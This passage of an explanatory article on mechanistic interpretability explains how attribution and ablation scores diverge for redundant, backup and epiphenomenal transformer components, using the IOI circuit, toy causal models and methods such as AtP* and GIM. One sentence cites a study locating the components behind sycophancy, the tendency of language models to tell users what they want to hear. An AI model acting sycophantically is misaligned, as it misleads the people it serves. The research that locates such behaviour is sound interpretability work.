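# Epiphenomenal and Redundant Components in Transformer Circuits

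## Transformer components, circuits and the two kinds of score

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how the network's parts produce those scores. Much of this research involves finding which parts are responsible for a given answer, and even a small model has more than a hundred parts.

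It is hard to tell how much each part of a transformer contributes to its answer. Some parts appear to push the model towards its answer, yet removing them hardly changes the answer. Others appear to do nothing until another part is removed, and then perform that part's function. A part is redundant if removing it has little effect because something else does, or can do, the same job. It is epiphenomenal if it appears to contribute but the model's behaviour does not depend on it, even when its possible substitutes are also removed. Both ideas depend on how a transformer adds up its parts' contributions to produce an answer.

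### The residual stream

For each token, the model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, which encodes the token and its position. Each layer reads the stream, computes a result and adds it back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added, and information stays in it unless a later layer adds its negative.

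An attention head, one of the two kinds of component that add to the stream, carries information from one token position to another. At a given position, it assigns a weight to that position and to each earlier one, takes the weighted average of the vectors there, multiplies it by a fixed matrix, and adds the result to the stream. The weights show which positions a head takes information from, but not how the matrix transforms that information. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel, and their outputs add together, so an analyst can treat each head as a separate component.

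An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. Researchers say that heads and MLP layers "read from" and "write to" the stream, by which they mean only these multiplications and additions.

After the last layer, a final normalisation brings the vector to a standard size. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that much circuit research uses, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned gain and offset. Later models such as Llama 2 skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The model then applies the unembedding, a matrix with one vector for each token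 in the vocabulary. The dot product of the normalised stream with a token's vector is that token's logit, or raw score. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

### The IOI task and its circuit

Research on redundant heads repeatedly uses a task called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object of the last clause. A simple rule solves the task: find the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, which let them average over many examples.

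They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, which here is Mary's logit minus John's. If only those two tokens were possible, the logit difference would be the log-odds between them, as Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) note in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on IOI sentences, and at that value Mary is about 35 times as probable as John. Anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out, so a part that only makes the model more likely to output a name doesn't change the score. The logit difference is therefore useful for studying how the model chooses between Mary and John, but not how it predicts that a name comes next.

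Because the stream is a sum, the logit difference is very nearly a sum as well:

logit difference = (e·d + c₁·d + c₂·d + … + cₙ·d) / σ

Here e is the embedding at the last position, c₁ to cₙ are the outputs of the heads and MLP layers at that position, and d is the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John", with the fixed parts of the normalisation folded in. The formula omits a constant that comes from the model's offsets. The terms are not fully additive because the model computes the scale σ from the whole stream, so a change in one term rescales all the others. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) fixes σ at its value in the original run, so that each term is exactly one part's share of the total.

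A component usually means a single attention head or a whole MLP layer. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and 12 MLP layers. The more recent models that Li and Subramani (2026) examine in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have between 234 and 1,188 components. Researchers can also divide MLP layers into individual neurons, of which the same models have hundreds of thousands.

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that a researcher claims is responsible for one behaviour. Through these connections, one component's output becomes part of another's input. Wang and colleagues test such a claim by replacing the output of everything outside the circuit with an average that carries no information about the answer, then checking whether the circuit still does the task.

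Their IOI circuit has 26 attention heads, which they found by tracing influence backwards from the logits. They label each head by its layer and number within the layer, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. Thirteen of the heads, in layers 0 to 8, detect which name occurs twice and steer later heads away from it. The other thirteen fall into three groups.

| Group | Heads | What the name refers to |
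|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | They attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | They take on the copying when a researcher removes the name movers |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | They attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to |

### Direct and total effect

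Suppose that component A adds something to the stream, and that component B, in a later layer, takes it in as part of its input. A's output then has two routes to the answer:

```
direct route:     A ----------> final sum -> normalisation -> unembedding -> logits
indirect route:   A ---> B ---> final sum -> normalisation -> unembedding -> logits
```

The direct effect of A is the change in the output when a researcher alters A and holds every other component at its value from the original run, so that A can affect the output only directly. The total effect is the change when the researcher alters A and lets the model recompute everything after it, so that A can also affect the output through later components.

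In an invented example that ignores the rescaling by σ, A contributes 2.0 to the logit difference, B contributes 1.0 and the rest of the model contributes 0.5, for a total of 3.5. Removing A while holding B fixed leaves 1.5, so A's direct effect is 2.0. If B's contribution depends entirely on what A supplies, removing A and letting B recompute eliminates B's 1.0 as well. That leaves 0.5, so A's total effect is 3.0.

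Many components have no direct effect on a given answer. The model computes the logits for the next word from the stream at the last position, here "to". A head that acts at the second "John" adds its output to a different stream, so it can affect the answer only if a later head moves information from that output to the last position. Such a head may still have a large total effect through later heads.

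Papers differ in how strictly they define a direct effect. McGrath and colleagues exclude every route through a later component, while Wang and colleagues exclude routes through other attention heads but allow those through MLP layers. Only the stricter definition corresponds to a single term in the sum above.

### Attribution and ablation

An attribution score estimates a component's contribution from an unmodified run of the model. The most literal version, projection, takes the dot product of the component's output with d and divides it by σ, which gives that component's term in the sum. Other versions use the attention weights alone, or the gradient of the logit difference, which is how steeply that difference would change if the component's output changed slightly. Attribution takes little compute because it scores all the components together, whereas intervening takes a separate run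 for each component. Li and Subramani chose gradient-based estimates for this reason.

To compute an ablation score, a researcher replaces one component's output with zeros, with its average over some set of inputs, or with its output on a different sentence. The rest of the model then recomputes, and the score is the resulting drop in the logit difference. Many researchers treat this as the stronger kind of evidence because it measures what the model does without the component, with no need to estimate what the component was contributing.

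McGrath and colleagues show that projection, with the scale held fixed, gives the direct effect of setting a component to zero, and that ablation gives the total effect. They track the logit of the model's top answer rather than a difference between two logits, but the argument still applies. If nothing later in the model responds to the missing output, the direct and total effects are equal, and the two scores can differ only because of σ.

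Later components may respond to an ablation by getting worse, because they have lost an input they relied on, but the architecture does not guarantee this. If they do get worse, ablation removes the component's own contribution and reduces theirs as well, so the ablation score should be at least as large as the attribution score, as with the 3.0 against 2.0 in the invented example. McGrath and colleagues expected this pattern, but found that the two scores disagreed in most layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters. Li, Khargonekar and Shen more cautiously use both kinds of score without assuming that attribution equals the effect of an intervention, because the final normalisation and the interactions between components can both be nonlinear.

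### What depends on the choice of score

Researchers use these scores to decide what belongs in a circuit, and others then build on that circuit. Li and Subramani name model editing and safety interventions among the applications that assume a behaviour has its own separable set of components. They also found that changing the scoring method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Two attribution methods, applied to the same model and task, selected circuits with an average overlap of only 0.23, where 0 means nothing in common and 1 means identical. One of those methods, applied to two different tasks, selected circuits that overlapped by 0.56.

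A score can also point to the wrong components altogether. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer for gene activity data, and ranked its 324 heads by how well their attention recovered known regulatory links between genes. The model's score for predicting the effects of genetic perturbations was 0.704 after the attention patterns of the top five heads were flattened and 0.703 after the same was done to the top ten, which the paper counts as no effect. Removing 20 random heads lowered the score to 0.697. That drop is small but statistically clear, and anyone who took the ranking as a list of the heads that matter would have expected it from the top-ranked heads instead.

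Pruning raises the opposite worry, that an analyst may discard components a task needs. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes a method for extracting the heads and MLP layers that a single task needs, with the aim of making inference faster. Ablating one component at a time can mislead an analyst here, because removing a head may have no effect only while its substitute is still in place. If the analyst prunes both because of their separate scores, the behaviour may be lost. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, draws on earlier pruning work to caution that heads may contribute to a particular task even if many of them can be removed without hurting the model's overall performance.

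A component that the model uses can also appear inactive. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports on the components behind sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear. One of them, head 7 in layer 30, was found only through ablation. An analyst relying on attention patterns alone would have left it out of the circuit.

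## What makes a component redundant or epiphenomenal

Removing a redundant or an epiphenomenal component on its own hardly changes the model's behaviour. Researchers can tell the two apart only by also removing any components that could take over the component's role. The behaviour then gets worse if the component was redundant and stays the same if it was epiphenomenal.

A redundant component and its substitute may both be active in the intact model. In other cases, one is a backup that does little until a researcher removes the other.

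### A word from the philosophy of mind

Epiphenomenalism is the view that events in the brain cause mental events, but mental events have no physical effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) gives two nineteenth-century comparisons. Thomas Huxley, a defender of epiphenomenalism, likened the mind to the whistle on a steam engine, which does nothing to move the train. William James, an opponent, said that epiphenomenalism treats the mind as a shadow that has no influence on the traveller's steps.

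Epiphenomenalism has to explain why pain seems to make people wince. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* stresses how strongly mental events seem to have effects. The epiphenomenalist explanation is that one brain event causes both the pain and the wince, much as a change in the weather causes both a falling barometer and a storm. In a transformer, the attribution score makes a component seem to affect the output. A head may attend to the right name on every sentence that the model completes correctly, only because the head and the components that produce the answer all depend on the same earlier information.

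Strict epiphenomenalism holds that mental events have no effects at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epiphenomenalism* sets out a weaker version, on which mental events may affect other mental events but never anything physical, even indirectly. The weaker version suits transformers better, because later components read nearly everything that earlier ones write. A component can change several others and still be epiphenomenal if none of those changes alters the behaviour in question.

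Circuit papers seldom define "epiphenomenal", and related work on language models uses it loosely. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) applies it to information about whether an answer is correct, which several models encode but seem hardly to use when they answer. Removing that information still changed about 5.5% of answers, so it counts as epiphenomenal only if a change of that size is negligible. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) similarly finds that the nesting depth of brackets can be read from the model's internal vectors, but deleting the directions that encode depth has almost no effect on the task. Both papers are about information in the residual stream rather than about heads or MLP layers. A head can carry both information that the model ignores and information that it needs, so a result about one piece of information doesn't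 establish whether the head itself is epiphenomenal.

A formal definition comes from neuroscience, where researchers dispute whether brain waves influence behaviour or merely accompany the firing of neurons. According to *A Causal Formulation of Spike-Wave Duality* (2025), variables Z are epiphenomenal to an outcome Y, given predictors X, if

P(Y | X; do(Z)) = P(Y | X)

The notation do(Z) means that someone sets Z by intervention instead of just observing it. If Z is the waves, X the neurons' spikes and Y the behaviour, the equation requires that intervening on the waves leave the relation between spikes and behaviour unchanged. According to the paper, waves that affect behaviour only through spikes still have a causal influence, even though they may seem to do nothing once a researcher has recorded all of those spikes. Similarly, a transformer head can easily be mistaken for epiphenomenal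 if it has no direct effect on the answer but a large total effect through later heads.

### Which behaviour, inputs and intervention

A component is redundant or epiphenomenal only relative to a specified behaviour, set of inputs and intervention. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, for instance, a head that raises both names' logits equally could look epiphenomenal for choosing between the names but still be essential for predicting that a name comes next.

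Whether two components appear redundant can depend on the inputs used to test them. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives an example in which one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both feed a later component that predicts country names. On a narrow set of texts, the two neurons may have nearly identical effects, so removing either one changes little. More varied texts could reveal that they respond to different things.

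*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) identifies six choices in designing the intervention: how finely to divide the model, which type of component to replace, what value to replace it with, at which token positions, whether to destroy a signal or restore one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. Two papers that choose differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same head without either having made an error.

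### Overdetermination and preemption

Ablating one component at a time tests whether the output would have been different without it. Mueller traces this test to the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 analysis of causation in terms of what would have happened without the cause. The test works well when an effect has one sufficient cause but can fail when there are two.

Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. The bottle would still have shattered without Suzy's throw, or without Billy's. This is overdetermination, in which two sufficient causes act at once. If we test each throw separately by asking whether the bottle would have shattered without it, we wrongly conclude that neither throw broke the bottle.

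Preemption also involves two potential causes, but only one of them acts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), two assassins aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him, and B, seeing A pull the trigger, does not shoot. If A had not fired, B would have, and the dictator would still have died. The test therefore fails to identify A's shot as the cause of death. It also fails to reveal that B was ready to shoot. One would have to remove both assassins to find that the death depended on the pair.

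Mueller classes the backup name movers as preemption, along with the Hydra effect, in which a later attention layer compensates for an ablated one. He adds that single ablations still find the active component and miss only the backup. This is true when the backup offsets only part of the ablation's effect, as in the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, where later layers restored roughly 70% of the lost logit at middle depths. If the backup offsets the whole effect, ablating the active component changes nothing, and single ablations miss both.

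There is less evidence for overdetermination. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same answer, their effects usually add up, so ablating any one of them makes a measurable difference. He still considers redundancy common, partly because researchers can prune trained networks heavily without losing much performance. That evidence is indirect, since pruning may also remove parts that never did anything.

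### Four toy cases

Dyrkolbotn (2017) points out in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that philosophers have used both terms without settling exactly what they mean. Dyrkolbotn defines them with structural equations, which give the value of each variable in terms of the variables that directly determine it. These equations also make the possibilities in a transformer easy to compare.

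Let L be the logit difference and let a be the amount that component A writes towards the right answer. The value of a is 2 in the intact model and 0 when A is removed. The rest of the model contributes a constant 1, and we ignore the rescaling by σ.

```
additive:     L = 1 + a
backup:       L = 1 + a + b          b = 0 while a = 2;  b = 2 once a = 0
erasure:      L = 1 + a + e          e = -a
saturation:   L = 1 + min(a + b, 2)  b = 2
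```

In the additive case, no other component responds to A. The logit difference is 3 with A and 1 without it, so removing A lowers the difference by 2. Projection also gives A a score of 2, so an analyst could use either method.

**Backup.** Component A writes 2 in the intact model. Component B writes 0 while A is present and 2 when A is removed. The logit difference L is 3 with or without A, so A has an attribution score of 2 and an ablation score of 0. B scores 0 on both because it writes nothing in the intact model and removing it alone doesn't change L. A component with no function would have the same scores as B, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that measurements of single components in the intact model cannot always distinguish the two. Removing A and B together lowers L from 3 to 1, which shows that A is redundant and B is its dormant backup.

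**Erasure.** Component E always writes the negative of what A writes. The intact logit difference L is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. Removing A leaves E with nothing to cancel, so L stays at 1, and removing both components also leaves it at 1. A again has an attribution score of 2 and an ablation score of 0, but this time it is epiphenomenal, because none of the model's remaining preference for the right answer comes from A. E is not epiphenomenal, because removing it alone lets A's contribution reach the output and raises L to 3, which gives E an ablation score of −2. A is therefore epiphenomenal only while E remains in place.

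**Saturation.** A and B each supply 2 to a later part of the model that passes on at most 2. Removing either one reduces the supply from 4 to 2, which is still enough to keep the output at 2, so the ablation score is 0. The gradient is also 0, because a slight change in either supply leaves the total above the limit. Removing both lowers the output by 2. This is overdetermination, and Mueller describes a smoother version in which two neurons push a third onto the flat upper part of its response curve. Both scores for A are 0 even though the model uses it, so an analyst who looks only for components whose scores disagree would miss this case.

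### Why the disagreement is not enough

A has an attribution score of 2 and an ablation score of 0 in both the backup and erasure cases. From these scores, an analyst can infer that something downstream offsets A's removal, but not whether A was useful to the model in the first place.

McGrath and colleagues make the same point with a model of one equation. An input u sets a variable x equal to u, and the output is

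y = x + f(x, u)

Some functions f leave y unchanged when a researcher sets x to 0. One is erasure, f = −x, which makes y equal to 0 for every x. Another is self-repair, in which f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise, so y equals u with or without the intervention. With u = 2, these functions describe components E and B above.

The two functions also require different information. An eraser needs only x, the earlier component's output, which it cancels. A repairing component also needs u, because once x is gone it must supply the missing value from another source. A backup head must therefore have its own route to the relevant part of the input.

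Philosophers have developed more refined theories of causation to deal with preemption, and these may help where the simple test fails. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility lies with the layer that acts in the intact network or with the components that compensate after an ablation, and they suggest that Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causation might provide an answer. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses Halpern's later version of the theory, which lets the tester hold other factors at their actual values. In the assassin example, we suppose that A doesn't shoot and B still holds fire, as B in fact did. The dictator then survives, so A's shot caused his death.

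This gives the right answer for the assassins, but it doesn't distinguish the backup case from the erasure case. Removing A lowers L from 3 to 1 if B stays at 0, and from 1 to −1 if E stays at −2. Both drops equal A's direct effect of 2, which projection had already measured.

Lewis's solution has a similar problem. He counted one event as a cause of another if a chain of dependence connects them, even when the last event doesn't depend on the first. In the erasure case, E's output depends on A, and L depends on E's output, so A would count as a cause of L. Mueller warns against reasoning along such chains in neural networks and repeats a standard counterexample, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but we wouldn't say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

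A practical test for hidden redundancy has the same ambiguity. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) proposes comparing an ablation in the full model with the same ablation in the bare circuit, where everything outside the circuit is off. If a part of the circuit has an equivalent outside it, removing that part should do more damage in the bare circuit. This happens in the backup case, where removing A causes a loss of 2 instead of 0 once B is off. But the erasure case gives the same two numbers if the circuit omits E. The comparison can therefore show that the circuit is missing something that matters to A's effect, but not whether the missing part is a substitute or an eraser.

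### Switches and counterweights

In the toy backup case, B switches on when A disappears, but the same numbers also fit the rule b = 2 − a, which gives 0 when a is 2 and 2 when a is 0. Under this rule, B always opposes A in proportion, and removing A only takes away what B was opposing. A single removal can't distinguish these behaviours because it measures B at only two values of a. Reducing a to 1 would distinguish them. McGrath and colleagues' self-repair function would produce the full 2 as soon as a departed from its normal value, while the proportional rule would produce 1.

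Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran an experiment of this kind on the IOI circuit. They moved the outputs of two name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, in steps from their values on one sentence to their values on a matching sentence with the names swapped. At each step, they measured the contributions of ten heads in later layers, using 300 sentence pairs. For seven of the heads, the contribution rose along a nearly straight line as the name movers' original signal weakened. Four of the seven, 10.2, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9, are backup name movers. They call such heads counterweights and conclude that a head that seems to switch on as a backup was already opposing the name movers.

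The steady response is good evidence against a sharp switch in those seven heads. It is weaker evidence for an exactly straight line, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, because they tested their predictions at doses between those they had used to fit the line. The four backups also responded much less than negative name mover 10.7, with slopes of 0.02 to 0.13 in magnitude, compared with 0.89. Two other backups, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no clear response. A dormant backup may still act as a switch in another circuit or under a different intervention.

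If the proportional rule is right, it also complicates the line between redundant and epiphenomenal components. Suppose A writes a and B writes 2 − a. If an analyst treats B as a single component, A is redundant and B is its backup. But the analyst can also split B into one part that writes 2, which it gets from the input, and another that writes −a. The first part then supplies the whole answer and the second erases A's output, so A is epiphenomenal. Because the model's computation is the same under both descriptions, a claim about redundancy needs to state whether its components are heads, neurons or something smaller.

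### Patterns of scores

Once the analyst has chosen the units, removing A together with its suspected partner distinguishes the toy backup case from the toy erasure case. This causes a drop of 2 when the partner is the backup B, and no drop when it is the eraser E. E is also easier to find than B because it has a negative attribution score in the intact model.

In real models, a large drop in performance from removing a component and its partner together is evidence of redundancy only if removing the partner alone has little effect. Otherwise, the partner may account for the whole drop. If removing a component with its partners has almost no effect, the component may still be redundant, because the chosen partners may not include every substitute. In the table, "attribution" means projection, except in the saturation case, where it means the gradient.

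| Attribution score of A | Cost of removing A alone | Cost of removing A and its partner | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | About the sum of the separate costs | A contributes independently (additive case) |
| High | Near zero | High | A is redundant, and the partner can replace it (backup case) |
| High | Near zero | Near zero | A is epiphenomenal if no further substitute remains; a partner with a negative attribution score suggests erasure |
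| Near zero | Near zero | High | A is a dormant backup, or A and its partner are both active and either is enough (saturation case) |
| Near zero | High | High | A contributes through later components |
| Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | A is irrelevant to this behaviour, unless a further substitute remains |

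## Measuring how much a component appears to contribute

An analyst needs an attribution score to place a component in one of these cases. The score can come from projection, gradients or attention weights, which differ in how much compute they require and what they leave out.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution is the usual name for projection, which gives a component's own term in the sum for the logit difference:

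score = (c · d) / σ

Suppose the component's output c is (3, 1), the difference d between the two answers' unembedding vectors is (1, −1), and the scale σ is 2. The dot product is 3 − 1 = 2, and dividing by σ gives a score of 1, so the component adds 1 to the logit difference. A negative score would mean that the component shifts the logit difference toward the wrong answer. One forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) is enough to score all the components.

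The logit difference is a sum of such terms, so the score equals the direct effect of setting the component's output to zero while holding σ fixed. A component that writes the same vector on every sentence can therefore have a nonzero score. To score only the part that varies across sentences, an analyst can first subtract the component's average output from c.

Holding σ fixed can change the measured effect of removing a component. Suppose the component contributes 2 to the dot product and the rest of the stream contributes 4, so the logit difference is (2 + 4)/2 = 3. With σ fixed at 2, removing the component leaves 4/2 = 2, a loss of 1. But removing it may also shorten the vector that the model normalises, which lowers σ. If σ falls to 1.6, the logit difference is 4/1.6 = 2.5 and the loss is only 0.5. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization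 via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, count this rescaling as a form of self-repair, since a smaller σ amplifies the other components' outputs.

Direct logit attribution leaves out all influence through later components. An output of (1, 1) scores 0 in the example above, but a later head could read that vector and change the answer. Anything written at an earlier position also scores 0. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) compared direct with total effects for the neurons of Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, treating each neuron at each token position as a separate unit. The median ratio of direct to total effect was 0, so at least half of these units had no direct effect. Among those that had one, the median ratio was 0.77.

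### Attribution patching

Gradient scores cover the indirect routes as well. The most common is attribution patching, which needs a clean sentence and a corrupted one, such as the same sentence with different names. It estimates how the logit difference L on the clean sentence would change if a component's output a took its value from the corrupted sentence:

estimated change in L = (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂L/∂a

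The gradient ∂L/∂a comes from the clean run. If no later component reads a, and σ is fixed, the gradient is d/σ, or (0.5, −0.5) in the example. A clean output of (3, 1) and a corrupted output of (1, 3) then give an estimate of −2. Replacing the corrupted output with zeros gives −1, which is the projection score with its sign reversed. Many papers flip the estimate's sign so that useful components score above zero. If later components read a, the gradient also includes their response, so attribution patching estimates the total effect.

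According to Kramár and colleagues, the gradient-based estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for every component together. Intervening on each unit separately would be far slower. On a text of 1,024 tokens, for example, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron units to test.

Attribution patching is fast because it assumes the model's response is linear between the clean and corrupted values, but the accuracy of this approximation depends heavily on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with real patching in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) tries to predict such failures from the curvature of the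 model's response. On the IOI task, it predicts small errors in GPT-2 and large ones in Pythia-410M, so good results on GPT-2 are weak evidence that the method will work on other models.

### Effects that the gradient misses

Kramár and colleagues were mainly concerned with false negatives, components that matter but receive a low score. An analyst can catch false positives by actually patching the highest-scoring components, but this check misses components with low scores. Kramár and colleagues identified two causes of false negatives, saturation and cancellation.

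**Saturation** occurs when the clean value lies on a flat part of a nonlinear function and the corrupted value doesn't. Attention is prone to this because, when only one key changes, the softmax maps that key's raw score to a weight between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. If the raw score is 6 on the clean sentence and −2 on the corrupted one, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. But the slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so multiplying it by the change in score gives an estimated drop of just 0.02.

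**Cancellation** occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly offset each other. Suppose that replacing its output changes L by −2.0 directly and by +1.9 through later components, for a total of −0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is −2.0 + 1.995 = −0.005, one-twentieth of the true effect. This is a particular problem in searches for redundant components, because compensation by later components produces an indirect effect of the opposite sign.

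Kramár and colleagues propose AtP\*, which corrects for each separately. For saturation, it recomputes the softmax exactly with the corrupted query or key, and uses the gradient only for what happens after the attention weights. In the example, it would start from the true drop of 0.88. This correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The correction for cancellation is called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer, and combines the estimates:

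GradDrop score = (|I₁| + |I₂| + … + |I_L|) / (L − 1)

Here I₁ is the estimate with layer 1 blocked, and so on. Suppose a single later layer in a 12-layer model produces the whole indirect effect of +1.9. Blocking that layer leaves an estimate of 2.0, blocking the component's own layer leaves 0, and blocking any one of the other ten leaves 0.005. The combined score is 2.05/11, about 0.19. This is nearly double the true effect of 0.1, but it ranks the component high enough for the analyst to test it.

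Kramár and colleagues measure the improvement by the number of forward passes needed to find and confirm the most important units, and they plot it as curves instead of giving a single figure. On Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching already beat the other fast methods they tried, and AtP\* missed fewer important units than plain attribution patching did. For attention in Pythia-12B, most of the gain came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop helped more on single pairs of sentences than on averages over many pairs, because cancellation tends to affect different components on different sentences.

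The evidence that cancellation caused the remaining misses is suggestive but limited. GradDrop recovered three prominent neurons. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as cancellation would predict. The third had no direct effect, so something else must have hidden it, perhaps two indirect paths that offset each other.

### Integrated gradients and other corrections

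Integrated gradients uses the average slope between the clean and corrupted values instead of the slope at one end:

estimated change in L = (a_corrupted − a_clean) · average of ∂L/∂a along the path

In the saturation example, the average slope between 6 and −2 is about 0.11, and multiplying it by the change of −8 recovers the drop of 0.88. For one component with everything before it held fixed, a fine enough path gives the exact effect of patching. But using a separate path for every component would lose the speed advantage of gradients. A practical method has to move many components along the path together, which makes the individual scores approximate again, and it also needs a backward pass at every step.

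*When Attribution Patching Lies* instead adds a term for curvature. This takes two backward passes, one more than attribution patching, and a version with K steps takes 2K. A single curvature term corrects mild bends better than full saturation. In the same example, it would raise the predicted drop from 0.02 to about 0.10, still far below 0.88.

Li and Subramani used relevance patching, or RelP, for some of their circuits. It keeps the formula for attribution patching but changes the rules for computing the gradient through nonlinear steps. *RelP* (2025) tested it on the IOI task in eight models and found that it correlated better with real patching than the plain gradient did. In GPT-2 small, the improvement was clearest for the residual stream and the MLP layers. Li and Subramani take the gradient on the corrupted sentence, so their scores estimate the effect of restoring a clean value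 rather than destroying one.

### Redundancy inside a single head

AtP\* and integrated gradients both aim to match the effect of patching one component. But when either of two sources is enough to produce a behavior, patching one has little effect, so even an accurate estimate will be small. Edin and colleagues found this kind of redundancy inside individual attention heads and call it attention self-repair.

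Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions that hold the values 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 1. If an analyst removes the attention to either of the first two positions, the softmax moves that weight to the other, because the weights must sum to one, and the output is still 1. Removing both lowers it to 0. As in the saturated toy case, neither a single ablation nor the gradient reveals that the head depends on these positions. The gradient with respect to the raw attention score aⱼ shows why:

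∂L/∂aⱼ = sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

Here s is an attention weight and g is the gradient of L with respect to that weight. If every position with a sizeable weight has the same g, the differences are zero and the gradient is nearly zero. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), makes three changes to the backward pass and none to the forward pass:

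- It recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, which spreads the weights more evenly. Positions with different values then enter the sum, so it no longer cancels.
- It treats σ as a constant, as direct logit attribution does.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. With an input of 3, a query weight of 4 and a key weight of 5, the product is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but the plain gradient predicts 360 because it counts the input once through the query and again through the key.

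Edin and colleagues compared GIM with other methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The benchmark uses each method to score the connections between components, builds circuits of various sizes from the highest-scoring connections, and measures how much of the model's performance each circuit keeps. Higher benchmark scores are better, and a score above 1 means the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the whole model does.

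| Method | Average over all tasks | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients, path through activations | 1.30 | 1.82 | 1.63 |
| Integrated gradients, path through inputs | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 2.24 | 2.02 |
| Patching each connection for real | not available | 2.30 | 1.21 |

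Attribution patching did no better than chance on IOI in Qwen-2.5, but both corrections did better than chance. On average, integrated gradients raised the score from 0.93 to 1.56, and GIM raised it to 2.13. However, a method scores higher on this measure if it leaves out components that oppose the right answer. On the benchmark's other measure, where circuits score higher for behaving like the whole model, GIM and integrated gradients were about equal. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may have the advantage on the first measure because it separates helpful from harmful connections more accurately.

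The advantage also doesn't come mainly from handling redundancy. A related test scored input words instead of components and measured how much the model's prediction suffered when the top-scoring words were removed. For Gemma-2 2B on yes-or-no questions, the full method scored 0.59. It scored 0.53 without the softmax change, which targets self-repair, 0.37 without the fixed σ, and 0.09 without the halving.

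A GIM score also measures something different from a single ablation. It approximates the effect of changing several attention scores together, and Edin and colleagues acknowledge that this is the wrong effect to estimate when a real change would affect only one of them. A high GIM score and a small ablation effect can therefore both be correct for the same component.

### Attention weights

Attention weights cost nothing beyond the forward pass, and they are easy to read. A head's output at a position is

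output = Σⱼ sⱼ · vⱼ

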